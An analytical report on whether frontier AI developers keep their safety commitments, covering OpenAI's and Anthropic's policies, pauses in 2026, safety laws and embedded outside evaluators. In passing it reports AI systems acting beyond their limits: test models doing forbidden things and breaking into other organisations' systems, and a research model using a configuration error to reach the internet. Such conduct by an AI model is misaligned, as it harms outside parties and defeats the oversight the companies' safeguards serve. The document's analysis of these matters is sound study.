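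The studies' agreement is weaker evidence because they are not fully independent. All of them rely heavily on the companies' own documents, which favours companies with enough staff to write many. The Index also took its indicators for safety frameworks, and some of the evidence, from SaferAI, the nonprofit behind Stelling and colleagues' study, though the Index's own panel did the grading. If SaferAI misread a framework, the mistake could appear in both studies.

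How well a company appears to do depends heavily on the standard used. Meta scored 67% on the White House commitments, where any constructive step earned credit, but only a D+ in the Index, where experts judged whether its efforts were adequate.

The studies also found similar gaps in what companies disclose about security and in how their safety work is checked, so the public mostly has to take the companies' word on both. Wang and colleagues found little public evidence on the security of model weights, and the Future of Life Institute left security investment out of its Index because companies rarely disclose it. Reviewers for the Index found almost no truly independent review of the companies' safety tests, and seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read got no credit for involving internal auditors.

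None of the 30 White House indicators concerns giving up a profitable release or stopping a training run, so OpenAI's score of 83% is almost no evidence of whether it would keep an expensive promise.

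## What companies did when a promise became costly

A large company can publish a policy with little effort, so a better test of its promises is what it does when keeping one means losing time, computing power or revenue. OpenAI appears to have failed an early test of this kind, and Anthropic withdrew its most demanding promise before having to keep it. In 2026 both companies also held back models and delayed training at some loss to themselves, but mostly when no written promise required it.

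### OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured on controlling AI much smarter than people, and it set up a team called Superalignment to do the work. The team's leaders, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that the team had at times struggled to get computing power and that products had taken priority over safety. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people who knew the team's work, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

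The wording gave OpenAI some leeway, because the company had promised only a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. If it had secured 100 units by then, it would owe 20 units by July 2027, or 5 a year if it spread them evenly. If it was using 500 units a year by 2025, the promise would take up only 1% of that. OpenAI could also say that in May 2024 it still had more than three years left to deliver.

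That defence is weak because OpenAI had just broken up the team that was supposed to use the chips. OpenAI may have counted other teams' safety work towards the total. But it hadn't promised to report anything, so outsiders have had to rely on former staff and unnamed sources. If those sources are right, OpenAI broke an unusually specific promise when chips were scarce and it also needed them for its products.

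### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

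The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model don't help much if an attacker can simply use another. This is partly right, but a second unsafe model can still add a lot of risk. Suppose a rival's model gives an attacker a 10% chance of getting the help he needs, and an OpenAI model with loosened safeguards gives him an independent 10% chance. His overall chance rises from 10% to 19%.

OpenAI's exception also becomes easier to trigger as more companies reach the frontier. If each of nine rivals had an independent 10% chance of a careless release in a given year, the chance of at least one such release would be about 61%. The other conditions would still have to hold, but OpenAI itself decides whether they do. But OpenAI disclosed the exception in advance, so anyone who relies on the framework can take it into account.

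### How Anthropic's pause commitment changed

Anthropic made the best-known promise to stop when it said in its original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that it would pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment.

The old policy always had an exception, but Anthropic widened it well before 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for GovAI, the exception covered only an "extreme emergency" in 2023. In the second version, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

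A rival that was only slightly ahead and slightly less careful would not have met the 2023 test, but it could easily meet the later one. Anthropic put the wider exception in a footnote, and many people continued to believe that the company would pause regardless of what its rivals did.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. By itself, it promises to:

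- keep at least its existing ASL-3 protections for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons;
- describe what its models can do, and how it monitors them, if they become able to carry out serious sabotage;
- pursue the relevant goals in its own safety roadmap if a model can greatly speed up AI research;
- make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if there is strong evidence that they work better and the cost is comparable.

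The stricter measures are now recommendations for the industry. One is security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights. Another is that developers whose models reach certain levels of ability make a "strong argument" that those models add little to the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic says it will work towards these measures, but it commits to stronger safeguards only if other companies adopt them or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund add that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it couldn't keep its own promises.

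Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals had weaker ones. Under the new rule, it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do. The two rules would often give the same result if Anthropic knew exactly what its rivals were doing. But, as Karnofsky has pointed out, a company can rarely see its competitors' safeguards or internal models clearly. When Anthropic doesn't know, it keeps the safeguards it started with, which are weaker under the new rule.

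Anthropic also changed the threshold for AI that does AI research. The earlier policy set a threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model reached it, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year, so a model could replace entry-level researchers without reaching it.

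In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish more. Every three to six months, it must issue a Risk Report on its public models and any internal models that it thinks add significant risk. In each report, it must estimate the overall risk and explain why it decided to go ahead. The roadmap sets nearer-term goals, such as finding a way to attack Anthropic's own systems that works better than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if it has heavily redacted the report and the model could do the work of large, top-tier research teams.

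### Why Anthropic gave it up

Anthropic said that several problems had combined. It couldn't prove that its models were dangerous, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The US government had shifted its focus towards competitiveness and growth. And a single company might be unable to build the safeguards for the next levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

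Anthropic could have defined the next levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it said this would have defeated the purpose of the policy. That is a fair point in its favour, since a company that cared only about appearances would probably have kept the word "pause" and quietly made sure it never applied.

Karnofsky also thought a pause by Anthropic alone could backfire. In the politics of early 2026, he expected it to make the company look deluded and help its rivals raise money and hire. He thought the leader of a race is in a better position to propose a draw than someone who has dropped out. He could imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should stop by itself, but had very little confidence that anyone could write them down in advance.

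This argument is plausible but hard to limit. If a company has to stay near the front to be heard, it will have the same reason not to stop next year as it has this year. The original commitment was supposed to prevent this by setting the conditions for stopping before the pressure arrived.

Some people asked why Anthropic hadn't waited until a model reached a threshold and then used its exception. Karnofsky replied that doing so would have led other developers to conclude that companies drop such commitments as soon as they become inconvenient. He preferred to change the policy openly and early. That is more honest than using the exception at the last minute, but it also means nobody will know whether Anthropic would have kept the promise.

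Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They compared three options. Anthropic could keep the commitment, pause and fall behind. It could keep the commitment but use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its own model added little risk. Or it could drop the commitment, say why and offer something else. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

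They still thought the public had lost something, because a pause would have shown governments that Anthropic believed the danger was real. A Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but carries on won't have the same effect. They also worried that competitors would weaken their own policies without copying the reports. They argued that if Anthropic thinks only regulation can solve the problem, it should push harder for regulation.

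But Anthropic had more than three options. Williams and Freund themselves suggest that it could have promised a minimum number of safety staff, or a board vote before releasing any model above a certain level. It could also have promised a short delay, long enough to fix specific weaknesses without dropping out of the race. In November 2026 Anthropic chose a similar delay, though it hadn't promised one.

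### What Anthropic promised and what people heard

Karnofsky describes the old policy as containing "implied" commitments to pause. Williams and Freund note that others think the commitments were stronger. Going by what Anthropic wrote, the others are right about the pause itself, but the policy also gave Anthropic several ways to avoid pausing.

| What Anthropic wrote | What it amounted to |
|---|---|
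| It would pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards fell behind (2023) | A promise |
| It might relax its restrictions in an extreme emergency (2023) | A reserved right, too narrow to cover ordinary competition |
| It would define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model (2023) | A promise to write something down, with no minimum standard for what it wrote |
| It might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones (second version) | A reserved right, wide enough to cover ordinary competition |
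| The policy was "a public commitment" not to train or deploy catastrophic models without adequate safeguards (2025) | A promise, subject to the exception above |
| Its board could amend the policy (all versions) | A reserved right |

Anthropic explicitly called the pause a commitment, and readers were entitled to believe it. But the text gave them no basis for thinking that the commitment was permanent or, after the second version, that it would hold regardless of what competitors did.

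The promise to define ASL-4 has received less attention. Anthropic began using ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and nine months later it still described its higher levels as "largely undefined". It had changed how the levels worked in the meantime, so this may not count as a breach, but people waiting for the definition never really got it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, alleged that people had relied on Anthropic's pause commitment. If they did, withdrawing it was more serious than a change of mind, because a promise can affect other people's decisions before the company has to act on it. An engineer might have chosen Anthropic over OpenAI because of the commitment, or a legislator might have thought that a stricter law could wait. Anthropic kept whatever it had gained from any such decisions when it withdrew the promise.

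Some evidence suggests that this happens in recruiting. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He doesn't say whether the pause commitment was one of these practices, but it is an obvious candidate.

The strength of the charge depends on when people relied on the promise and what they had read. Someone who joined in early 2024 had seen only the narrow exception. By 2025, a new employee could have found the wider one in the footnote, but Anthropic's description of the policy as a public commitment was much easier to find. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct the false impression. Anthropic had little reason to correct it, since seeming stricter than it was helped its reputation.

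Karnofsky objects to treating every loosening of a commitment as dishonourable. He argues that this would make companies afraid to admit mistakes, and says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first policy if he had expected this reaction. He also denies that Anthropic can revise its policy whenever it likes, saying that he began pushing for this change in February 2025 and it took a year. Both points are reasonable, but a company can be right to change a promise and still owe people some warning. Anthropic's new policy took effect the day the company announced it.

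### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In April, before the incidents that dominated the rest of the year, Anthropic decided to give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because the model was so good at hacking. The decision had little to do with the thresholds in the RSP. Anthropic had removed references to cyber operations from the policy two months earlier, and before that had listed them only as an ability it was still assessing.

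From July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta disclosed that models they were testing had done things they had not planned or had forbidden, and in some cases had broken into other organisations' systems, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*.

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its most advanced training and was moving resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The main pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI gave two reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*: its own incident in July, and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks in the company's Preparedness Framework.

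On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold. The company said Astra had played no part in the July incident, but that it had still delayed some of the model's development to strengthen and test its protections (Exame's *OpenAI limita modelo 'poderoso' após IA atingir nível crítico de risco cibernético* (2026)). It reserved the strongest cyber functions for a group of testers. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model.

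OpenAI's handling of Astra was the closest any company came in 2026 to following its framework as written. OpenAI tested the model, found that it was over a threshold, and then delayed and restricted it. However, it released Astra within days of confirming the result.

Later in September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped using them internally, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that it restarted on 1 October, about a week after the pause became public. By then it had cut off internet access for this training and used teams of AI agents to look for other ways out. They found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it had fixed.

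Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* says the research model got out on 2 September, but earlier reports gave the date as 20 September. If 2 September is right, OpenAI continued training for about three weeks before it stopped. It didn't announce the restart until 23 October. METR and Redwood Research, which had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems during a pilot review earlier in the year, said they had not verified the company's repairs to them.

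Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, later wrote that the September pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, and that they had decided on it without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards (Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026)). OpenAI's 2025 clause would have let it relax its requirements if a rival was careless, but here it accepted a delay despite being uncertain about its rivals. This is some evidence that the company will sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage on its own, although neither man said how large it was.

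On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour, an explanation that doesn't mention a capability threshold.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company would use the time to make its weights harder to steal and its models more reliable, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its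 next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

The training delay was separate from Anthropic's decisions about releases, though some headlines described it as a pause on releases. Anthropic had also postponed the general release of some advanced models because they didn't meet the standards it thought more capable models should meet, and had limited its own use of one model while testing continued (IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*). It didn't stop releasing models altogether, and had announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Smaller research projects continued during the training delay.

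Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using a new model to help develop more powerful ones. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes the wait as applying to research on future models, so staff could still use the new model for other work. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The wait should give researchers some time to notice a fault before the model passes it on to the next one, but two weeks may not be enough to find a fault that the model hides.

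Amodei presented Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, though he wrote that the company hoped to formalise them over time.

Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than six to twelve months (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). On those figures, the delay gives up about an eighth to a quarter of Anthropic's lead over Chinese developers, if they keep working at the same pace, and nearly half of its lead over an American rival three months behind.

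Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45. Scripps News put the company's value at around $1.3 trillion, so the rise was worth roughly $200 billion. This is weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay, because other news may have moved the price, including unconfirmed rumours that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to break encryption. But if investors do reward safety delays, even an insincere company has a good reason to announce one.

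The reaction also differed from what Karnofsky had predicted in February, that Anthropic would look deluded if it stopped alone. Within hours, OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal for limits on very powerful AI. Karnofsky had been talking about a much larger pause, and the summer's incidents had changed the politics. Even so, a developer could evidently slow down a little by itself at the end of 2026 without being ridiculed.

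### Did the written promises make the difference?

The table covers the main cases from 2026. "Outside confirmation" means someone other than the company could check the step itself, not just repeat the announcement.

| What the company did | Did a written promise require it? | What it cost | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners (April) | No; the February policy had no cyber threshold | Probably sales; no figure | Customers could see that they had no access |
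| OpenAI paused some frontier training and delayed parts of Astra's development (August) | Partly; a Critical model needs safeguards during development | Two weeks for the main pause; no figure in money | None reported |
| OpenAI kept Astra's strongest cyber functions for testers (September) | Broadly; a Critical model needs safeguards before release, but OpenAI chooses them | Some sales; no figure | Users can test what the model refuses |
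| OpenAI stopped training and using its most capable models (September) | No threshold cited | At least several days; a "real" competitive cost, by its own account | None reported for the pause; METR and Redwood had not verified repairs to weaknesses they had found |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | No threshold cited | A planned product release | Journalists reported the decision, and customers never got the model |
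| Anthropic postponed the release of some models and limited its use of one (autumn) | It cited its own standards but no specific threshold | "Costly delays", by its own account | None reported |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks (November) | No | Part of its lead; its shares rose | None reported |
| Anthropic began a trial of a 14-day wait (November) | No | Up to two weeks for each new model | None reported |

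Only the two decisions about Astra clearly involved a written threshold, and in August OpenAI was also responding to an incident. In the other cases, the companies either cited no threshold or did something their policies didn't require. This fits Karnofsky's view that no frontier company would slow down much because of such a policy, though companies did slow down in 2026 for other reasons.

The frameworks may still have helped indirectly. OpenAI probably knew how dangerous Astra was because it had promised to run such tests, and both companies had staff whose job was to ask whether a model was safe to release. Researchers have a much harder time objecting to a release if nobody has measured the risks. But if frameworks work mainly by informing people inside a company, outsiders can't use them to predict when the company will stop.

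Anthropic's delay is particularly awkward for its own policy. A few weeks earlier, METR had estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and thought that much of the increase came from AI itself. This closely resembles the threshold in version 3.0 of the policy, which was two years of progress in one. It doesn't prove that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because METR used a different baseline and measured a particular kind of task. But Amodei didn't attribute the delay to the threshold, and under version 3.0 crossing it would have committed Anthropic to its roadmap goals, not to a delay.

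### Incidents, pressure and other motives

OpenAI's August and September pauses both followed incidents, and critics can reasonably say that it acted only after it had been embarrassed. But a company that learns its models can escape from a test environment should become more careful even if the public never finds out. The timing of the pauses therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI was responding to embarrassment or to new evidence of risk.

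Outsiders may learn more from what the company does afterwards. A company that cares mainly about the danger should keep the pause going until it has good evidence that the repairs work, while one that cares mainly about the headlines can end it once attention has moved on. OpenAI searched hard for further flaws and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but it restarted quickly, and outsiders couldn't judge whether it had waited long enough.

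Anthropic denies that an incident caused its delay. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's pause, which TechCrunch had linked to a series of incidents. But Anthropic was under a lot of public pressure. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory, and more than 100 people had protested outside its offices on the day it listed. Amodei had argued for slowing down since September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), so the November protests can't be the whole explanation.

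OpenAI also had a commercial reason to pause, because it was short of computing power in September. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, to keep enough capacity for existing ones, while Altman was discussing a voluntary safety pause with staff. Chips that aren't training a new model can often serve customers instead, so a pause may have cost OpenAI less than it appeared to. Nobody has shown that the shortage influenced the decision, and it doesn't explain why OpenAI also stopped using its best models internally.

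A model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. If GPT-6.1 Astra had broken into a customer's systems, OpenAI might have faced lawsuits and lost business, so even a company indifferent to catastrophe could have shelved the model. Anthropic's weights are among its most valuable property, so it would want to protect them from thieves even if they posed no danger to anyone else. The steps are no less useful because of these motives, but they are weaker evidence of what the companies would do if a danger fell only on other people.

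Anthropic's critics suspect a further motive. When Amodei called in June for the government to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected people to accuse the company of seeking rules that would lock in its lead, or of using fear as marketing. A delay fits the marketing theory fairly well, since it signals to customers that the next model will be powerful, but it fits the other theory badly, because a company protecting its lead wouldn't normally give up six weeks of it.

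Amodei says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, partly disagrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and at other times has its decision forced by circumstances. The cases in the table are consistent with his view.

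In the same essay, Amodei wrote that he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz also questioned this new promise, because he saw no explanation of why Amodei holds that belief or of how Anthropic would find out that it was wrong. Altman and Brockman similarly said that week that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that made humanity lose control of its future.

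Anthropic's 2023 promise to stop came with tests, thresholds and an officer responsible for carrying it out. Amodei's new promise depends only on what the company's leaders come to believe, so an outsider could hardly ever show that they had broken it. The January review of the training delay will give an early look at how they make such a judgement, because Anthropic will decide for itself whether it has made enough progress to start training.

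## Whether outside checks and law can make the promises hold

Anthropic will both make and judge its decision in January. People who hold the third main view of safety promises object to this because they think a promise counts only if someone outside the company can check it and penalize the company for breaking it.

Outside checks and legal penalties do little without each other. Suppose a company would earn $500 million by breaking a promise, and the fine is $1 billion. The expected fine outweighs the gain only if the company thinks it has more than a 50% chance of having to pay. If the fine is $1 million, the company gains by breaking the promise even if a regulator is certain to find out.

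Amodei accepts much of this. In June 2025, when Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, he called instead for a national standard that would require developers to publish their testing policies. Anthropic and its main competitors already did so, but he argued that they might lose the incentive as their models grew more powerful, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. He went further in a November 2026 essay, quoted by thezvi, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

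### Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material changes. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. In both states the developer decides most of what its framework contains. A company's own statement is often the only evidence that it followed its framework. Illinois has passed a law on audits that would address this weakness.

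The European Union's AI Act applies regardless of what a company has promised. It requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate the models, test them with simulated attacks, secure them against hackers, and report serious incidents.

| Law | Main duties | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
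| New York, RAISE Act | Similar, with 72 hours to report incidents | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| European Union, AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks; test models; report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more |

The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. A developer with revenue of $36.5 billion a year takes in $100 million a day, so it would take about 15 minutes to bring in California's maximum fine for one violation. The European maximum would be about $1.1 billion, or 11 days' revenue. If keeping a promise meant a delay that cost $500 million, the maximum European fine would deter the company from breaking it if the company thought the chance of paying was above about 46%. The Californian fine would hardly matter, though fines for several violations could add up, and a company might still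 fear the publicity.

The European Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, which could cost a developer more than any fine. It gained the power to enforce the duties on these models only in August 2026, and no regulator appears to have fined a frontier developer under any of these laws so far.

In February 2026, within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the watchdog group The Midas Project made the first serious accusation under the law, alleging that OpenAI had broken it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity as a precaution. The Midas Project read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring extra safeguards at that level to stop the model itself from deceiving people or sabotaging their work, and said OpenAI had released the model without them.

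OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work alone for long periods), which it believed this model lacked.

OpenAI may well be right about what it meant. But it wrote the ambiguous sentence, interpreted it after someone complained, and tested whether the model was autonomous enough for the rule to apply. In contract disputes, courts often read an unclear term against the party that drafted it. SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks, so a developer may be safer with vague wording than with precise wording. California's attorney general, who enforces the law, does not appear to have taken a public position on the complaint.

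A law of this kind also gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises ten safeguards and delivers eight, while another promises five and delivers all five. The first is probably safer, but it is the one that has broken the law. Its lawyers would advise it to promise only eight next time, or to write that it "may consider" the other two.

Anthropic and OpenAI can get round this with the separate compliance documents they have written. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's as proof that a company will make one submission for the law and another "for real". OpenAI published its version about three months after The Midas Project's complaint, though nobody has shown that the complaint was the reason. The companies have a reasonable defence, because they would stop publishing ambitious goals if each one became a legal liability. But keeping separate documents leaves the more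 demanding promises about as hard to enforce as they were before the law.

Legislators could reduce the problem by specifying what a framework must contain, as the European rules partly do, but such requirements are also hard to write. Mowshowitz likes the risk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish, which he thinks often embarrass the companies, but he doesn't know how to write a legal requirement for them that an unwilling developer couldn't game.

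### False statements about safety

Older laws against deception may cover some promises that the AI laws do not. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. In 2016, it sued Volkswagen for advertising "clean diesel" cars that the company had rigged to cheat on emissions tests.

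These laws work best against statements of fact. If a developer says that outside experts tested a model before its release to see whether it could help someone make bioweapons, and no such test took place, the claim is false. Courts usually treat vague statements such as "We take safety seriously" as boasting that nobody relies on.

A promise about the future is harder for the FTC to enforce, because a company that says it will pause and changes its mind three years later has not necessarily deceived anyone. The FTC would have a much better case if it could show that the company never meant to pause, or kept advertising the promise after privately deciding to drop it. Anthropic openly withdrew its pause commitment, so a case based on the withdrawal alone would probably be weak. A case based on what it let people believe beforehand would be stronger, but Anthropic could point to the exception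 in its footnote.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This partly closes the gap left when a developer keeps a safety policy separate from the framework the law requires. Anthropic can do this with its Responsible Scaling Policy, but it might still break the law if it falsely claimed to be following that policy.

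Securities law became relevant to Anthropic when it listed its shares in November 2026. Investors who bought shares on the basis of a listing document can sue the company over a materially untrue statement in it, generally without proving intent to mislead. For the company's later statements, they usually have to prove intent or recklessness.

Securities law protects investors, but most of the people a dangerous model might hurt are not investors. If a company lied about its safety tests and its shares kept rising, shareholders would have no losses to sue over. Securities law also rewards warnings more than precautions. A company that tells investors its safeguards might fail is better protected in court if they do, even though the warning makes nobody else safer.

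On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Opening an inquiry does not accuse a company of wrongdoing, and most inquiries never become lawsuits. But the FTC can demand internal documents, so it could compare the companies' public statements with their conduct, which none of the compliance studies could do.

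### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators saw what companies chose to show them. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR as saying that it had tried out informal tests with Anthropic and OpenAI before some releases, but had no formal arrangement or guaranteed access. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it got internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. METR acknowledged that its methods would not have worked against a developer trying to game the review.

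In September 2026 Amodei promised evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI made a similar commitment. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic was developing three tiers by mid-October.

| Tier | What evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, for now) | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
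| Second | More information | Their findings, without approval; Anthropic can redact some details, and they can publicly dispute the redactions |
| Third (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams see | Much the same as the second tier |

The six METR staff have Anthropic hardware and desks in Anthropic's offices. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. They have the right to publish about risks, incidents and Anthropic's own practices. Anthropic must keep its redactions narrow. METR can publicly dispute a redaction but can't reveal the hidden text, so readers would know about the dispute but couldn't tell who was right.

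Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted more control than this. Reuters reported that they had sought a large say over what reviewers published because they feared leaks of trade secrets, and that Anthropic had become more open as talks went on. The worry is real, since details of how a company trains a model can matter both to its competitors and to anyone judging whether the model is dangerous. Mowshowitz calls the original commitment excellent but says that, for this reason, it hasn't entirely worked in practice.

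Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, compared them with the teams of resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. He expected METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents and to miss things in areas they couldn't get to. John Strand, who owns another security firm, was delighted by the arrangement and hoped other developers would copy it. They may both be right, because six evaluators can find problems without being able to certify that they found them all.

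Outside checks also need good tests, not just better access. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* summarises research Anthropic published in November on weaknesses in common safety evaluations. One weakness is that many tests ask a model a harmful question once and count a refusal as a pass, but a real user can get the answer by asking again or leading up to the question gradually. Anthropic recommends simulating whole conversations and failing the model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. A law that requires outside testing but doesn't cover such details could let a developer pick an easy test.

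The developers also choose their evaluators, and can presumably choose different ones next time. METR takes no money from AI companies, but if it lost Anthropic's goodwill it would lose access, which an organisation that examines frontier models needs almost as much as money. The problem is worse for an evaluator that charges the developer. Credit-rating agencies had this arrangement before 2008, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities and could shop around for a better rating.

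An outside evaluator who finds something alarming has no power to stop the model. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, said that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. She said someone must also set standards for the tests, report failures to people outside the company, and make developers fix the problems.

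### The White House accord and a standards body

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, a board committee to oversee them, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty.

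The outside auditor improves on the 2023 White House commitments, which included outside red-teaming but no check on whether companies kept their other promises. But the third view also calls for a penalty, which is missing here. The auditor's usefulness also depends heavily on who chooses it and what it can publish.

Anthropic mentioned the accord in October when it announced METR's new access. The accord contributed little to that decision, because Amodei had promised embedded evaluators earlier in September. Trump had said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση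 μοντέλων* (2026).

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed a standards body that would test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht reports that the idea comes from Hassabis's July essay, which proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) for stockbrokers. FINRA works because brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it, it can fine or ban them from the business, and a government agency supervises it. An AI body that companies could leave at will would be more like the chemical industry's Responsible Care program.

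Musk's proposal for peer review would include three or four of the leading Chinese companies. Competitors have the expertise to review each other's models and an incentive to find faults, but also to exaggerate them. Each company would also have to show its unreleased models to its competitors, who are the last people it wants to see them.

### What Anthropic has asked Congress for

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI. Smaller companies would be exempt. Diario TI gives the most detailed summary:

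1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as when they released it, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or third parties that they license, would test the models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
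3. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators, in an arrangement similar to bank supervision.
4. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
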